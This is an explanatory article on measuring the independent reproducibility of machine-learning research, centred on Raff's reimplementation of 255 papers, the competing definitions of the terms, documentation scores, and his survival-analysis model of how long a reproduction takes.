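# Independent reproducibility of machine-learning papers: how it is measured, and why released code does not settle it

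## Rerunning the authors' code and reimplementing from the paper

A machine-learning paper is reproducible to the extent that others can obtain the results it reports. Most papers in the field propose a method for learning from data and support it with experiments run entirely on computers, so checking one takes only code, data and computing time. The reproducer, who may be a person, a team or an AI agent (a language model that runs commands, writes code and reads the results), can check a paper in two ways. In a rerun, the reproducer executes the code that the authors released. In a reimplementation, the reproducer writes new code from the paper without consulting the authors' code. The term "independent reproducibility", for the property of a paper whose results others can obtain by reimplementation, comes from Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning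 Research* (2019). Raff holds that a paper needs this property to be scientifically sound and complete.

Suppose researchers publish a new way of training an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. They report that it labels 84% of a public set of test images correctly, against 81% for the usual training method, and they post their code. Marta downloads the code, runs it and gets 84%. Joost reads the paper, writes the training program himself and gets 81%. Their results differ because a few lines of the posted code, which the paper doesn't describe, make the program classify ten cropped versions of each test image and average the answers. The researchers did this only for their own method, and the averaging accounts for the entire three-point improvement.

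Marta's 84% rules out a mistyped table or an invented number, and it gives her a working program to build on. It doesn't test the authors' main claim, that their training method beats the usual one. A failed run might have taught her even less, because reruns can fail for mundane reasons, such as a file missing from the released materials (the code, data, trained model and instructions that authors publish with a paper), a software library that has since changed, or an unlucky random start. Some fail for more serious reasons. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which proposes lighter checks on experimental results, describes authors who train a model several times and report the best attempt, which may be why nobody else can match it. It also criticizes hidden averaging at test time.

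Joost's failure comes from a paper–code discrepancy, a point where the released code does something other than what the paper describes. But he cannot know that from his 81% alone. His program may have a bug, or the authors may have omitted a detail that belongs to their method, in which case the method works and the description is at fault. If he had reached 84%, he would have had the best evidence either of them could get, because a result that survives a second program written by someone else does not depend on quirks of the first. Even then, both programs could share a flaw in the data, such as test images that also appear among the training images.

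### Words that trade places

Researchers mostly agree that rerunning the authors' code and reimplementing from the paper are different checks, but they disagree about what to call them. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, call the rerun "replication" and keep "reproducibility" for when an independent team recreates the same qualitative results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society of computer scientists, uses the words the other way round on its badges for papers. "Results Reproduced" means that an independent group obtained the result with the authors' own materials, while "Results Replicated" means that the group developed its materials entirely by itself.

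The ACM used to define the two terms as Raff and Farris did. In 2020 it swapped the definitions to match usage in other sciences, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It did not change the badges on earlier papers, so the same words can mean opposite things on a paper from 2019 and a paper from 2021. Raff and Farris also switched to the ACM's new definitions two years after their essay, in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote.

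That survey also shows how much else the word covers. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them by main concern. The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of several models is better. Reruns by another team accounted for 16.8% and reimplementations for 15.8%, so only about a third of the papers focused on either check. The others dealt with authors repeating their own results, incentives for rigour, keeping software working over the years, whether methods carry over to new data, and the quality of data labels. Usage still varies in papers from 2026. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system that packages a paper and its code to make them easier to run, defines reproduction as re-execution with author-released materials, while *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses "reproduce"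 whether or not there is code to run.

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) compares sixteen earlier sets of definitions and proposes classifying reproduction attempts by the materials the reproducer uses. Its four types range from R1 (the text alone) to R4 (text, code and data). The table lists them alongside the competing terms.

| Usage | Rerun | Reimplementation |
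|---|---|---|
| ACM, before the 2020 swap | replication | reproducibility |
| ACM, since the swap | reproducibility | replicability |
| Raff and Farris, 2022 | replication | reproducibility |
| Raff and colleagues, 2024 | reproducibility | replicability |
| Gundersen, 2020 | R4 Experiment (text, code and data); R2 Code (text and code) | R1 Description (text only); R3 Data (text and data) |

R2 fits poorly in its column because the reproducer has the authors' code but has to find other data to run it on. A success therefore supports the code more than the reported numbers. The types also describe the materials available, and a reproducer who could get the code may choose not to read it, as Raff did.

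Reproducing a result becomes easier from R1 to R4, but success becomes less informative. The review *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes R4 as having stronger reproducibility and weaker generalizability. Running the same code on the same data will probably give the same result, including any error in the code or the data. R1 uses new code on new data, so a matching result is harder to get, but it means that the method works beyond one program and one dataset.

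### What a rerun is worth

The case for releasing code predates most machine-learning research. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described how their geophysics group at Stanford published its work on CD-ROM, with buttons in figure captions that recalculated the figures from their data, parameters and programs. They complained that other people rarely redid the work in a seismology thesis, and one of their first goals was for researchers to be able to rebuild their own results a year later. They labelled each figure as reproducible or not, and checked the labels by deleting the figures and rebuilding them. They wrote that a clerk could now do this instead of an expert. In their latest progress report, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations counted as reproducible. Most of the others were line drawings, and some came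 from a parallel computer or from other sites.

Another argument for releasing code is that one English sentence can be implemented in many ways. A reader may apply two steps in the wrong order or pick another version of a component, and careful writing reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Gundersen calls written language a poor replacement for code, citing a team that tried to match DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several necessary details missing from the first paper. Code matters most when a reimplementation fails, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the cause was an ambiguous sentence, a bug or a false result. Joost, for example, needs the code Marta downloaded to find out why he got 81%.

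Numerical noise complicates this further. Raff and Farris recount experiments from the 1990s in which the software researcher Les Hatton gave several independent implementations of one algorithm the same inputs and parameters and found that they agreed to only one significant figure. So a small gap between a paper's results and those of a reimplementation may not mean that either contains a mistake. The finding is also a reason to distrust a number that only one program has produced.

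Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, rejected the idea that a rerun counts as reproduction in science. The paper was a response to Sonnenburg and fifteen co-authors, who had written that reproducibility would be easy to achieve in machine learning if researchers shared their full code. Drummond used the history of the speed of light as a counterexample. In 1671 Rømer observed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Bradley's work on apparent shifts in the positions of stars convinced most of them more than fifty years later, by reaching the same conclusion from a quite different experiment. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the rival explanations. Drummond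 concluded that a second experiment has more power the more it differs from the first, and that an exact rerun is therefore the weakest form of reproduction. At best it would catch fraud, which Drummond thought too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

Claerbout and Karrenbach consider it a merit of their method that a clerk with no expertise can carry out the check, whereas Drummond argues that a check requiring no judgement about the idea cannot validate the idea. Drummond seems right about that, as the invented paper illustrates, but the dismissal of everything else a rerun does is harder to accept. A rerun can expose honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the code it requires is often the only means of explaining a failed reimplementation. Fraud also seems a more realistic concern than it did in 2009, judging by the fabricated papers and paper mills that Hicsonmez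 and colleagues cite. As for the burden, Claerbout and Karrenbach spread their system to the other fourteen members of their group with a one-hour training session, though the group already shared its software.

Most later writers see limited value in rerunning released code. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* called a rerun "a weak form of reproducibility" but defended it as an important first step. Gundersen sees little if any value in rerunning code on identical hardware, and some in running it on a different computer with different supporting software. Raff and Farris call open code valuable, but they take it as an axiom that work is at best ineffective science if others can rerun it but never independently recreate it. Reruns also depend on code being available, and the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues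 examined.

### Scoring papers or attempting them

There are two ways to put a number on the reproducibility of a field. One is to score papers by what they include. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, took 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, and kept the 325 that were empirical. They drew up sixteen yes-or-no variables in three groups. Five concerned the method: whether the authors name the problem, the objective, the research method and the research questions, and whether they give pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in code-like steps. Four concerned the data: whether they share the training, validation and test sets and the results. The other seven covered the experiment, including the hypothesis, the hardware, the setup and the source code. Each group gets the fraction of its variables that the paper satisfies, and the overall score is the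 plain average:

score = (Method + Data + Experiment) / 3

The average paper scored 0.24 overall and 0.26 on the method group alone. The often-repeated 26% comes from the second score, and it means that the average paper documented about a quarter of the five method variables, not that 26% of papers are reproducible. No paper passed the survey's strict test, which required a paper to document every variable in a group.

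The two meanings are easy to confuse. Raff, who reimplemented 63.5% of the papers attempted, compared that figure with the 26% as if both were rates of the same kind. Even Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, describe the 26% as an indirect estimate of reproducibility. Gundersen and Kjensmo wrote that they had not tried to reproduce anything, and so could not vouch that the setups were described in enough detail to run. They still concluded that documentation practices made most of the reported results irreproducible.

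The invented paper shows how misleading such a score can be. Suppose its authors name their problem and give pseudocode (2 of 5), share the training and test images (2 of 4), and describe their setup and release the code for both method and experiment (3 of 7). The score is 0.44, well above average. If they add a sentence beginning "Our hypothesis is", the score rises to 0.49, because Gundersen and Kjensmo looked for explicit mentions of such things, partly to keep the survey quick and objective. If they instead add the sentence Joost needed, about averaging ten crops, the score stays at 0.44 because the setup already counts as described.

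Raff objects more generally that Gundersen and Kjensmo defined a paper as reproducible by its features without knowing whether those features affect anyone's chance of reproducing it. A study of reproducibility ought to find out whether shared code or a stated hypothesis helps, but a score that rises with each of them by construction cannot show that they don't. Scoring is still useful because it takes little enough effort to cover hundreds of papers, most of them drawn at random, and can track whether authors document more than they used to. A paper that omits its method surely cannot be reimplemented. But the score measures documentation, and inferring reproducibility from it requires evidence from attempts to reproduce papers.

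The other way to measure reproducibility is to attempt reproductions and count the successes. This gives a reproduction rate, the share of attempted papers (or claims) that meet a success criterion. The criterion is a rule, ideally fixed in advance, for deciding whether an attempt has obtained the paper's result. The rate depends on which papers are attempted, who attempts them, what criterion is used and how much effort is made.

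The choice of papers can change the measured reproduction rate severalfold. *RECLAIM* reports that its strongest AI agent reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and trained models available and 12% of those without code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took the most cited empirical papers of three years, while Raff chose topics out of personal interest, so neither sample is representative of the field. The rate also depends on who attempts the reproduction, because a specialist will correctly guess an unstated setting that a newcomer gets wrong. It depends heavily, too, on whether reproducers may contact the authors. Raff wrote to them, but Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues did not, because they held that the documentation should contain everything necessary.

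Whether a reproduction succeeds depends on the criterion. Suppose that Joost had got 82.6% for the new method and 80.5% for the old one. Neither number matches the published one, and the gap has shrunk from three points to about two, but the new method is still more accurate. This would count as a success under Gundersen's 2020 definition, because the reproducer draws the same conclusion, but not under a rule that required accuracy within one point of the reported figure. For papers with many experiments, the criterion also has to specify how many must come out right. Raff required at least 75% of a paper's claims to be reproduced, and Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues allowed partial success.

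Of the choices behind a headline reproducibility percentage, readers are least likely to see how much effort was spent on each paper. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues stopped after forty hours of focused work per paper, which they considered reasonable. Any such limit groups papers that could have been reproduced with another hour's work with those that could never be reproduced.

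## Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers

Raff set no time limit on his attempts, and the longest successful one in the 2019 study took four and a half years, with interruptions. The attempts began as work on JSAT, a Java library of machine-learning algorithms that Raff, a researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, extended by reading papers and programming the methods they described. On an earlier hobby project he had found that fixing a bug in an old program meant tracking down the paper and relearning it, so he took notes on JSAT's papers from the start. He also says that he skipped most advanced mathematics at university and relied on implementing methods as the fastest way to understand them. By the end of 2017 his notes covered enough attempts for him to study which kinds of paper he had managed to reproduce.

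### How papers got into the study

Raff included papers that proposed at least one new algorithm and that he first tried to implement between 1 January 2012 and 31 December 2017. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, most of them from 2000 or later. He left out anything from 2018 onwards because some papers take so long to reproduce that a recent one could be mistaken for a failure.

To keep his attempts independent, Raff also dropped a paper if he had seen the authors' code before his own version worked. He excluded papers by close friends, co-workers and academic advisers too, because he knew how they wrote and could easily ask them questions. He could use standard libraries such as PyTorch, which handles the routine parts of training neural networks, but he had to write the code for the results himself.

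He then recorded 26 features of each paper, which took about twenty minutes a paper. Together with selecting the papers, this took some six months. He picked features that were easy to collect and that someone might reasonably expect to matter. Some, like the number of authors, leave no room for judgement. Others, like the number of equations, needed a rule. Raff went through every paper line by line and counted a formula within a sentence only if it combined two variables or two operations, so P(x|y) counted and P(x) didn't. A few features are subjective, such as whether the paper looks intimidating at first glance.

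Raff recorded the papers' features after the attempts, from his notes and the papers themselves, so he already knew which attempts had worked. That knowledge could affect his view of how hard an algorithm was, though not a page count. This is particularly true for papers that he never got working and that had no public code, because he estimated the length of those programs by intuition.

### What counted as success

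For a paper to count as reproduced, Raff's own code had to confirm at least 75% of its claims, and the standard depended on the kind of claim. For a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, he required only the same order of magnitude. He accepted a reported speed-up of 700 times if he measured 300 times, because such ratios depend heavily on how well both programs are tuned. For comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to match. If the original method came first on 95% of tasks, his version had to come first on at least 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, of them (Raff's paper incorrectly gives 81%). As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, or better. He judged results without numbers, such as the quality of generated images, by subjective comparison.

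The invented paper from the previous section shows why the 10% rule had to come last. Joost got 81% where the paper reported 84%, which is well within 10%, even though the new method did no better than the old one. This fails the ranking rule, because a method that only ties with its rival no longer ranks first. But when a paper reports a figure and no ranking, the 10% rule may be the only one that applies. Raff doesn't say how many of his successes rest on each rule.

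It is also unclear when Raff settled on these thresholds. In the reviews published online by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, two of the three reviewers asked how he had decided that a paper's claims held up. One wondered whether it meant coming close to the reported scores or beating competitors. Their questions suggest that the submitted version did not spell out the thresholds, and Raff does not say in the final version that he applied them from 2012. He may have written them later to describe how he had been judging all along.

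### Which papers worked

By these rules Raff reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%. He then tested whether each of the 26 features was associated with success. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and success were unrelated. Ten features had p-values of 0.05 or below, which Raff counted as significant. The table gives the direction of each, with the success counts from Raff's appendix.

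| Feature | Papers that Raff reproduced | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (readings before he had a full implementation) | one: 45 of 45; two or three: 70 of 78; four or five: 33 of 57; six or more: 14 of 75 | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Emphasis | experiments: 66 of 80; both: 65 of 91; theory: 31 of 84 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Authors' reply to questions | reply: 22 of 26; no reply: 1 of 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as how fast a model learns) | stated: 138 of 192; partly: 3 of 8; not stated: 21 of 55 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
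| Algorithm difficulty (lines of code) | up to 500: 82 of 103; 500 to 1,500: 50 of 88; more: 30 of 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Computer needed | desktop: 135 of 213; graphics processor: 24 of 29; server: 3 of 3; cluster: 0 of 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pseudo-code | code-like: 14 of 17; none: 58 of 79; ordinary: 67 of 102; "step-code": 23 of 57 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Topic | deep learning: 27 of 28; search and retrieval: 17 of 22; Bayesian methods: 0 of 6; fairness: 0 of 4 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
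| Equations per page | fewer equations went with success | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | more tables went with success | 0.010 |

With 26 tests at the 0.05 threshold, one or two features would appear significant by chance even if none of them mattered. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a common correction, lowers it to about 0.002. Eight of the ten significant features remain significant at that level, but equations and tables do not. Both also lost their significance when Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, analysed the features jointly on part of the same data. The advice people most often take from the study, to use fewer equations, is therefore based on one of its weakest results.

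Readability has by far the strongest association with successful reproduction, but the association is hard to interpret. Raff graded a paper by how many times he had to read it before he felt that he had implemented the whole method and that only bugs could still prevent reproduction. But people also reread a paper when their program doesn't work, so the number of readings partly reflects the trouble he had and is likely to correlate with failure. A grade from a second reader who had never tried to implement the paper would be better evidence.

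Papers that needed six or more readings were on average three to six pages shorter than the others, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the papers themselves. Raff suspects that page limits lead authors to cut details of the method to make room for results, and he proposes raising the limits. Appendices don't seem to make up for the lost space, because papers with an appendix were no more readable than papers without one.

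Raff had expected pseudo-code to help. He sorted papers into those with no pseudo-code, those with a terse list of steps that refers the reader elsewhere for details ("step-code"), those with a mostly complete outline, and those with something close to a program. He reproduced 73% of the papers with no pseudo-code, about the same as for the two fuller kinds, but only 40% of those with step-code. Half of the step-code papers also needed six or more readings, against 28% of the papers with no pseudo-code. He suggests that authors who give no pseudo-code have to explain the method properly in prose, whereas a list of steps makes the reader jump between sections. That is plausible, but authors may also use step-code because a method has many parts, in which case the step-code would be a result of the difficulty.

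Equations also seem to affect reproducibility through readability. Papers that Raff could implement after one reading had 2.25 equations per page, while the other three groups had between 3.6 and 3.9. He also tested whether papers with more equations simply had harder algorithms, but found no significant association (p = 0.239). He suspects that tables help because they give the reproducer exact numbers to aim for. Graphs, which also present numerical results, had no significant association with success.

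Raff reproduced 37% of the theoretical papers and 83% of the experimental ones. He counted a paper as theoretical if it gave proofs or mathematical reasons for its choices. Every paper in the sample also proposed and tested an algorithm, so the 37% applies to method papers with a lot of mathematics, not to pure theory. If a theoretical paper also discussed practical matters or settled every hyperparameter, Raff moved it to the balanced group, where he reproduced 71%. That may explain much of the gap, since the papers left in the theory group did neither.

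The year of publication made no significant difference (p = 0.964). Raff remarks that, depending on one's perspective, either machine learning has no reproducibility crisis or it has had one for decades. The sample is poorly suited to settling this. It contains few early papers, and someone who picks up a paper from the 1980s in 2012 usually does so because the method has lasted. The newer papers had not yet gone through that selection, which could mask a real decline or improvement in reproducibility. The year in which Raff first tried to reproduce a paper made no significant difference either (p = 0.674), which is reassuring, since one might expect him to have improved with practice.

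Raff could not reproduce any of the ten papers that needed a cluster, a group of networked computers working as one, even though he had access to clusters. He guesses that the software for spreading machine learning over many computers was less mature than the software for graphics processors, and that authors leave out how they organised the cluster. He succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts at papers on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, compared with 59% of attempts at other papers. He suspects that libraries such as PyTorch partly explain the high rate on graphics processors. Applying the overall rate of 63.5% to recent papers requires accounting for both the cluster and deep learning results, because so much of the field is now deep learning and the field's most prominent models need clusters.

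Topic was also a significant feature, but four of the 26 topics have only one or two papers, although Raff meant each to have at least three. He doesn't claim that Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities, or methods for making predictions fair are irreproducible. He says he is not an expert in every area, and a specialist might have succeeded with all ten papers on those topics.

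### Papers with released code

For the question of whether released code indicates that a paper is independently reproducible, one feature matters most, and it is among the sixteen that failed the test. Raff recorded whether the authors had made their code available, without using it. The counts are in the appendix:

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code available (136 papers) | 92 | 44 | 67.6% |
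| No code available (119 papers) | 70 | 49 | 58.8% |

Papers with code did better by 8.8 percentage points. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the test compares the counts with those one would expect if code made no difference. In that case 63.5% of the 136 papers with code, or 86.4, would have succeeded, and there were 92. Each of the four counts is off by the same 5.6 papers. The test takes off half a paper as a correction for small samples, squares the remainder and divides it by each expected count:

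χ² = 5.1² × (1/86.4 + 1/49.6 + 1/75.6 + 1/43.4) ≈ 1.77

The p-value for this gap is 0.184 in the appendix but 0.213 in the paper's main table, and Raff doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five if released code and successful reproduction were unrelated, so the study detects no association.

The lack of a significant difference between papers with and without code does not show that there is no difference. The 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 3 points in favour of papers without code to about 21 points in favour of papers with it, which would be a large advantage. If the true difference were the observed 8.8 points, a study would need roughly 930 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Raff had 255. Raff reproduced 138 of 213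 papers with public data (64.8%) and 24 of 41 without (58.5%), which is not a significant difference either.

The gap might also be an artefact of the rule that protected Raff's independence, which was to drop any paper whose code he had looked at. If he got stuck on a paper and opened its public code, the paper left the sample, whereas a paper without public code stayed in as a failure. The rule may therefore have removed failures only from the group with code. Raff doesn't say how many papers he dropped, but twenty extra failures would be enough to bring the papers with code down to 92 of 156, or 59.0%, which is practically the rate of the papers without it. Counting a paper as a failure once he opened its code would have avoided the problem.

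Raff names two other possible influences, which would have opposite effects. Authors who plan to release code may leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code, or they may care more about reproducibility and write more carefully. Each could be true of some authors, and the effects could cancel out. Code release has also become more common over the years and probably varies by topic, so comparing papers with and without code is partly comparing different kinds of paper.

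In his essay *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), Raff calls open-source code "at best a weak indicator of reproducibility", which is a fair summary of the data. When he presented the study at NeurIPS, many people commented on this result. Half of them had been certain that released code would correlate with successful reproduction, and the other half thought it obvious that it wouldn't.

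Raff measured whether authors who release code write papers that others can implement without it. He never read a paper's code before succeeding in reproducing it, so his result does not show how much code helps a reproducer who reads it. A conference that requires code might make reruns much easier without changing this kind of reproducibility, which is what he expects from such a policy by itself.

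### Letters to the authors

Raff emailed questions about 50 of the papers to their authors. He counted an answer from any one author as a reply, and recorded no reply only after writing to all of a paper's authors. If he couldn't find a current address, he counted the paper as not contacted. Raff's paper reports separate results for papers whose authors replied and papers whose authors didn't. Subtracting both from the totals gives the results for the remaining papers.

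| Authors | Papers | Reproduced | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 26 | 22 | 84.6% |
| Did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Not contacted | 205 | 139 | 67.8% |
| All | 255 | 162 | 63.5% |

These figures are cited more widely than most of the study, often incorrectly. The 63.5% is the final rate for all 255 papers and already includes the 22 successes that followed a reply from the authors. The 84.6% is the rate for only the 26 papers whose authors replied. Gundersen and colleagues treat the two as before and after, writing that Raff saw reproducibility increase from 63.5% to 84% after contacting the authors. Hicsonmez and colleagues similarly write that it "increases to 85%" when the authors help.

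If all 22 of those papers would otherwise have failed, Raff would have reproduced 140 papers without the replies, or 54.9%, so the replies raised his overall rate by at most 8.6 points. If the 24 authors who did not reply had done so, and the same share of their papers had then worked, the rate would have been about 71%.

In The Gradient, Raff writes that a paper is not independently reproducible if one needs more than the paper itself and the earlier work it cites. An email from the author is more than that, so by this definition any of the 22 papers that needed the author's answer should count as a failure. The share of independently reproducible papers therefore lies between 54.9%, if all 22 needed it, and 63.5%, if none did.

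The 50 papers whose authors Raff contacted were not a random sample. He says he was often looking for information the papers lacked, so he presumably asked about those that gave him trouble. He succeeded with 46% of them, compared with 68% of the papers whose authors he didn't contact. Authors who were willing to help may therefore have helped him reproduce papers he was already struggling with, which would make their help more valuable than the supposed rise from 63.5% to 84% suggests.

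The comparison can't show whether authors' replies helped Raff reproduce their papers, because the authors chose whether to reply. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. They add that large replication projects in other disciplines saw no similar improvement when the original authors took part. An author who still works on the subject, remembers the details and keeps old files is also more likely to answer, and perhaps more likely to have written a usable paper. Raff suggests that a reply may simply have motivated him to keep going.

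An experiment would have to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of having an author who is willing to reply. One could, for example, collect replies about all the difficult papers and pass on a randomly chosen half. Still, the gap between 22 of 26 papers reproduced with a reply and 1 of 24 without one is hard to attribute entirely to differences between authors. It seems likely that at least some of these papers lacked something their authors could supply in an email.

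### Reasons for failure, and for caution

Raff's recollection of why attempts failed fits this. He hadn't recorded the reasons at the time, which he regrets, and the list in the paper is from memory. It has four items:

1. The authors explained a part of the algorithm in unclear or ambiguous notation or language.
2. They left out a step or a detail altogether.
3. They gave a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, but not its gradient, the formula that tells the program which way to adjust the model. Raff had to derive the gradient himself, which could be difficult, and his results then didn't match.
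4. They didn't mention a hyperparameter or some similarly "minor" detail that turned out to make a big difference.

All four are faults in the description. Raff adds that he rarely suspected a result of being false or the product of a seriously flawed program, but this is limited evidence because he excluded every paper whose code he had read before succeeding. He therefore couldn't compare paper and code while attempting the 93 papers he failed to reproduce, and like Joost, he couldn't tell a missing detail from a false result.

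The study's main limit is that Raff made all the attempts himself, and someone with a different education and other interests might have found different papers easy. He chose papers that interested him or suited JSAT, with a preference for nearest-neighbour methods, linear models and kernel methods, all of which are older than the current wave of deep learning. A sizeable minority of the papers covered well-known algorithms that others had implemented many times. For these he could consult lecture notes and similar material without looking at anyone's code, which must have made success more likely.

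It is therefore unclear whether 63.5% is too high or too low for the field. In his 2020 essay, where he gives the figure as 62%, Raff treats it as a lower bound, because people who know the other areas better might succeed where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think it is probably an overestimate, given the narrow range of methods. Both arguments are sound, and the data don't show which effect is larger. The safest interpretation is that the number is the success rate of one persistent programmer on papers he wanted to implement.

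The papers may not be independent of one another either. Raff says he regularly fails to reproduce some authors' work and regularly succeeds with others', even when both release their code. He left author identity out of the analysis. If a few authors wrote many of the papers, the study provides less evidence than 255 independent attempts would, and its p-values are too small.

Outsiders can repeat Raff's statistical tests but cannot check his verdicts on individual papers. He has published the data he recorded, but he removed the papers' titles to avoid "naming and shaming" authors over one person's failure. People have told him that this may be the least reproducible machine-learning research ever, and he repeats the remark himself. Still, he had a good reason to withhold the titles, because a single reproducer's failed attempt is weak grounds for discrediting a named paper.

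The reviewers liked the study. One called the biased sample its main weakness but recommended acceptance because the data were valuable. Another doubted, given the labour involved, that anyone could reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and thought a workshop might suit the subject better. In the published NeurIPS decision, the area chair, who oversees the reviews, called the study "a massive amount of work" and did not share the worry that it was about the practice of machine learning rather than machine learning itself.

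The third reviewer asked how long the attempts had taken. Raff had mentioned only the one that lasted four and a half years. However, he had already begun to doubt that a paper simply is or isn't reproducible, because an attempt that fails this year may succeed two years later. He suggested modelling the time until success instead.

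## Measuring how long a reproduction takes

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a paper that takes an afternoon to reimplement from the one that took Raff four and a half years. In 2019, Raff proposed modeling the time with survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A paper "survives" until an attempt to reproduce it succeeds, so shorter survival is better. He also asked whether the need to release code should depend on how long a paper survives, and gave the example of people who were then trying to rebuild GPT-2, a language model whose details OpenAI had partly withheld.

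Raff carried out the idea in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (AAAI 2021). In the acknowledgements, Raff thanks the third reviewer of the 2019 study for prompting the work and admits having "woefully underestimated" how long it would take.

### Attempts that end without success

Suppose Joost tries to reimplement five papers. He succeeds with three, after 2, 5 and 9 days, and gives up on the other two after 6 and 20 days. Simple counting suggests that he can reproduce three out of five such papers, or 60%, within nine days, but this treats the paper he dropped on day 6 as if he had worked on it until day 9 and failed. Leaving that paper out gives three out of four, or 75%, but ignores the fact that six days were not enough to reproduce it.

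Statisticians call such an attempt censored, because Joost knows only that it had not succeeded by day 6. The data give a lower limit on the true time, as Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part II* for patients still alive when a study closes.

The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a paper is still unreproduced at time t. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the usual way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes each paper until it is reproduced or the attempt ends. The curve starts at 1. Each time a success occurs, the curve is multiplied by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of papers still being attempted just before that time and d is the number reproduced at that time. Giving up on a paper leaves the curve unchanged but makes the next n smaller.

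| Day | Event | Papers open just before | Multiply by | S(t) | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | success | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 | success | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 6 | Joost gives up | 3 | – | 0.60 | 40% |
| 9 | success | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 20 | Joost gives up | 1 | – | 0.30 | 70% |

The estimate for day 9 is 70%. Each paper starts out counting for 20%. When Joost drops one on day 6, its 20% is split equally between the two papers still open, so the success on day 9 counts for 30%.

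### The hazard and the Cox model

The hazard h(t) is the rate at which successes occur at time t among the papers that are still open. On day 9, for example, Joost has two open papers and succeeds with one. The hazard and the survival curve contain the same information, because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t. The hazard is more convenient for asking which properties of a paper speed up its reproduction. Raff did this with the Cox model:

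h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here x is a property of the paper, say 1 if it is easy to read and 0 if it isn't. The baseline hazard h₀(t) applies to papers with x = 0 and may rise and fall in any way. The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio. If β is 0.69, the ratio is 2, so at any moment an open paper that is easy to read is being reproduced at twice the rate of one that isn't. The model assumes that this ratio is the same on day 3 as in year 3. With several properties, βx becomes a sum of terms, each with its own β.

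One can estimate β without knowing h₀, because only the order of events matters. Suppose two of Joost's five papers are easy to read and the ratio is 2. The chance that the success on day 2 belongs to a particular one of those two is

2h₀ / (2h₀ + 2h₀ + h₀ + h₀ + h₀) = 2/7

and the baseline cancels out. The method multiplies such fractions over all the successes and picks the β that makes the product largest. The paper that Joost dropped on day 6 appears in the denominators for days 2 and 5, and then disappears.

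### Raff's dates

Raff had not recorded times for the 255 papers, so he reconstructed them using start dates from Mendeley, where he kept his papers, and end dates from the change history of JSAT on GitHub. This gave him times for 90 of his 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, because a minority took months or years. These are calendar days, not hours of work, and Raff warns that a demanding job or working on several papers at once could have lengthened any of them.

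He dropped the other 72 successes because, he said, a survival model can't use a success without a time. But he knew that these successes had come before he compiled the study, so they could be treated as left-censored, and Clark and colleagues note that methods for this exist. Dropping them leaves 90 successes and 93 failures, which lowers the reproduction rate from 63.5% to 49%. Since JSAT is a Java library, the missing papers presumably include much of what he had built with PyTorch, and so many of his 27 successes in deep learning.

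Raff had no stopping dates for the 93 failures. He assumed that he had spent more time on them than on the successes, and gave each the successes' mean, 218.8 days, as its censoring time. To test this guess, he repeated the analysis with the median, 53.5 days. Algorithm difficulty lost significance, with its p-value going from 0.03 to 0.07, although Raff reports that no feature gained or lost significance. The results were otherwise similar.

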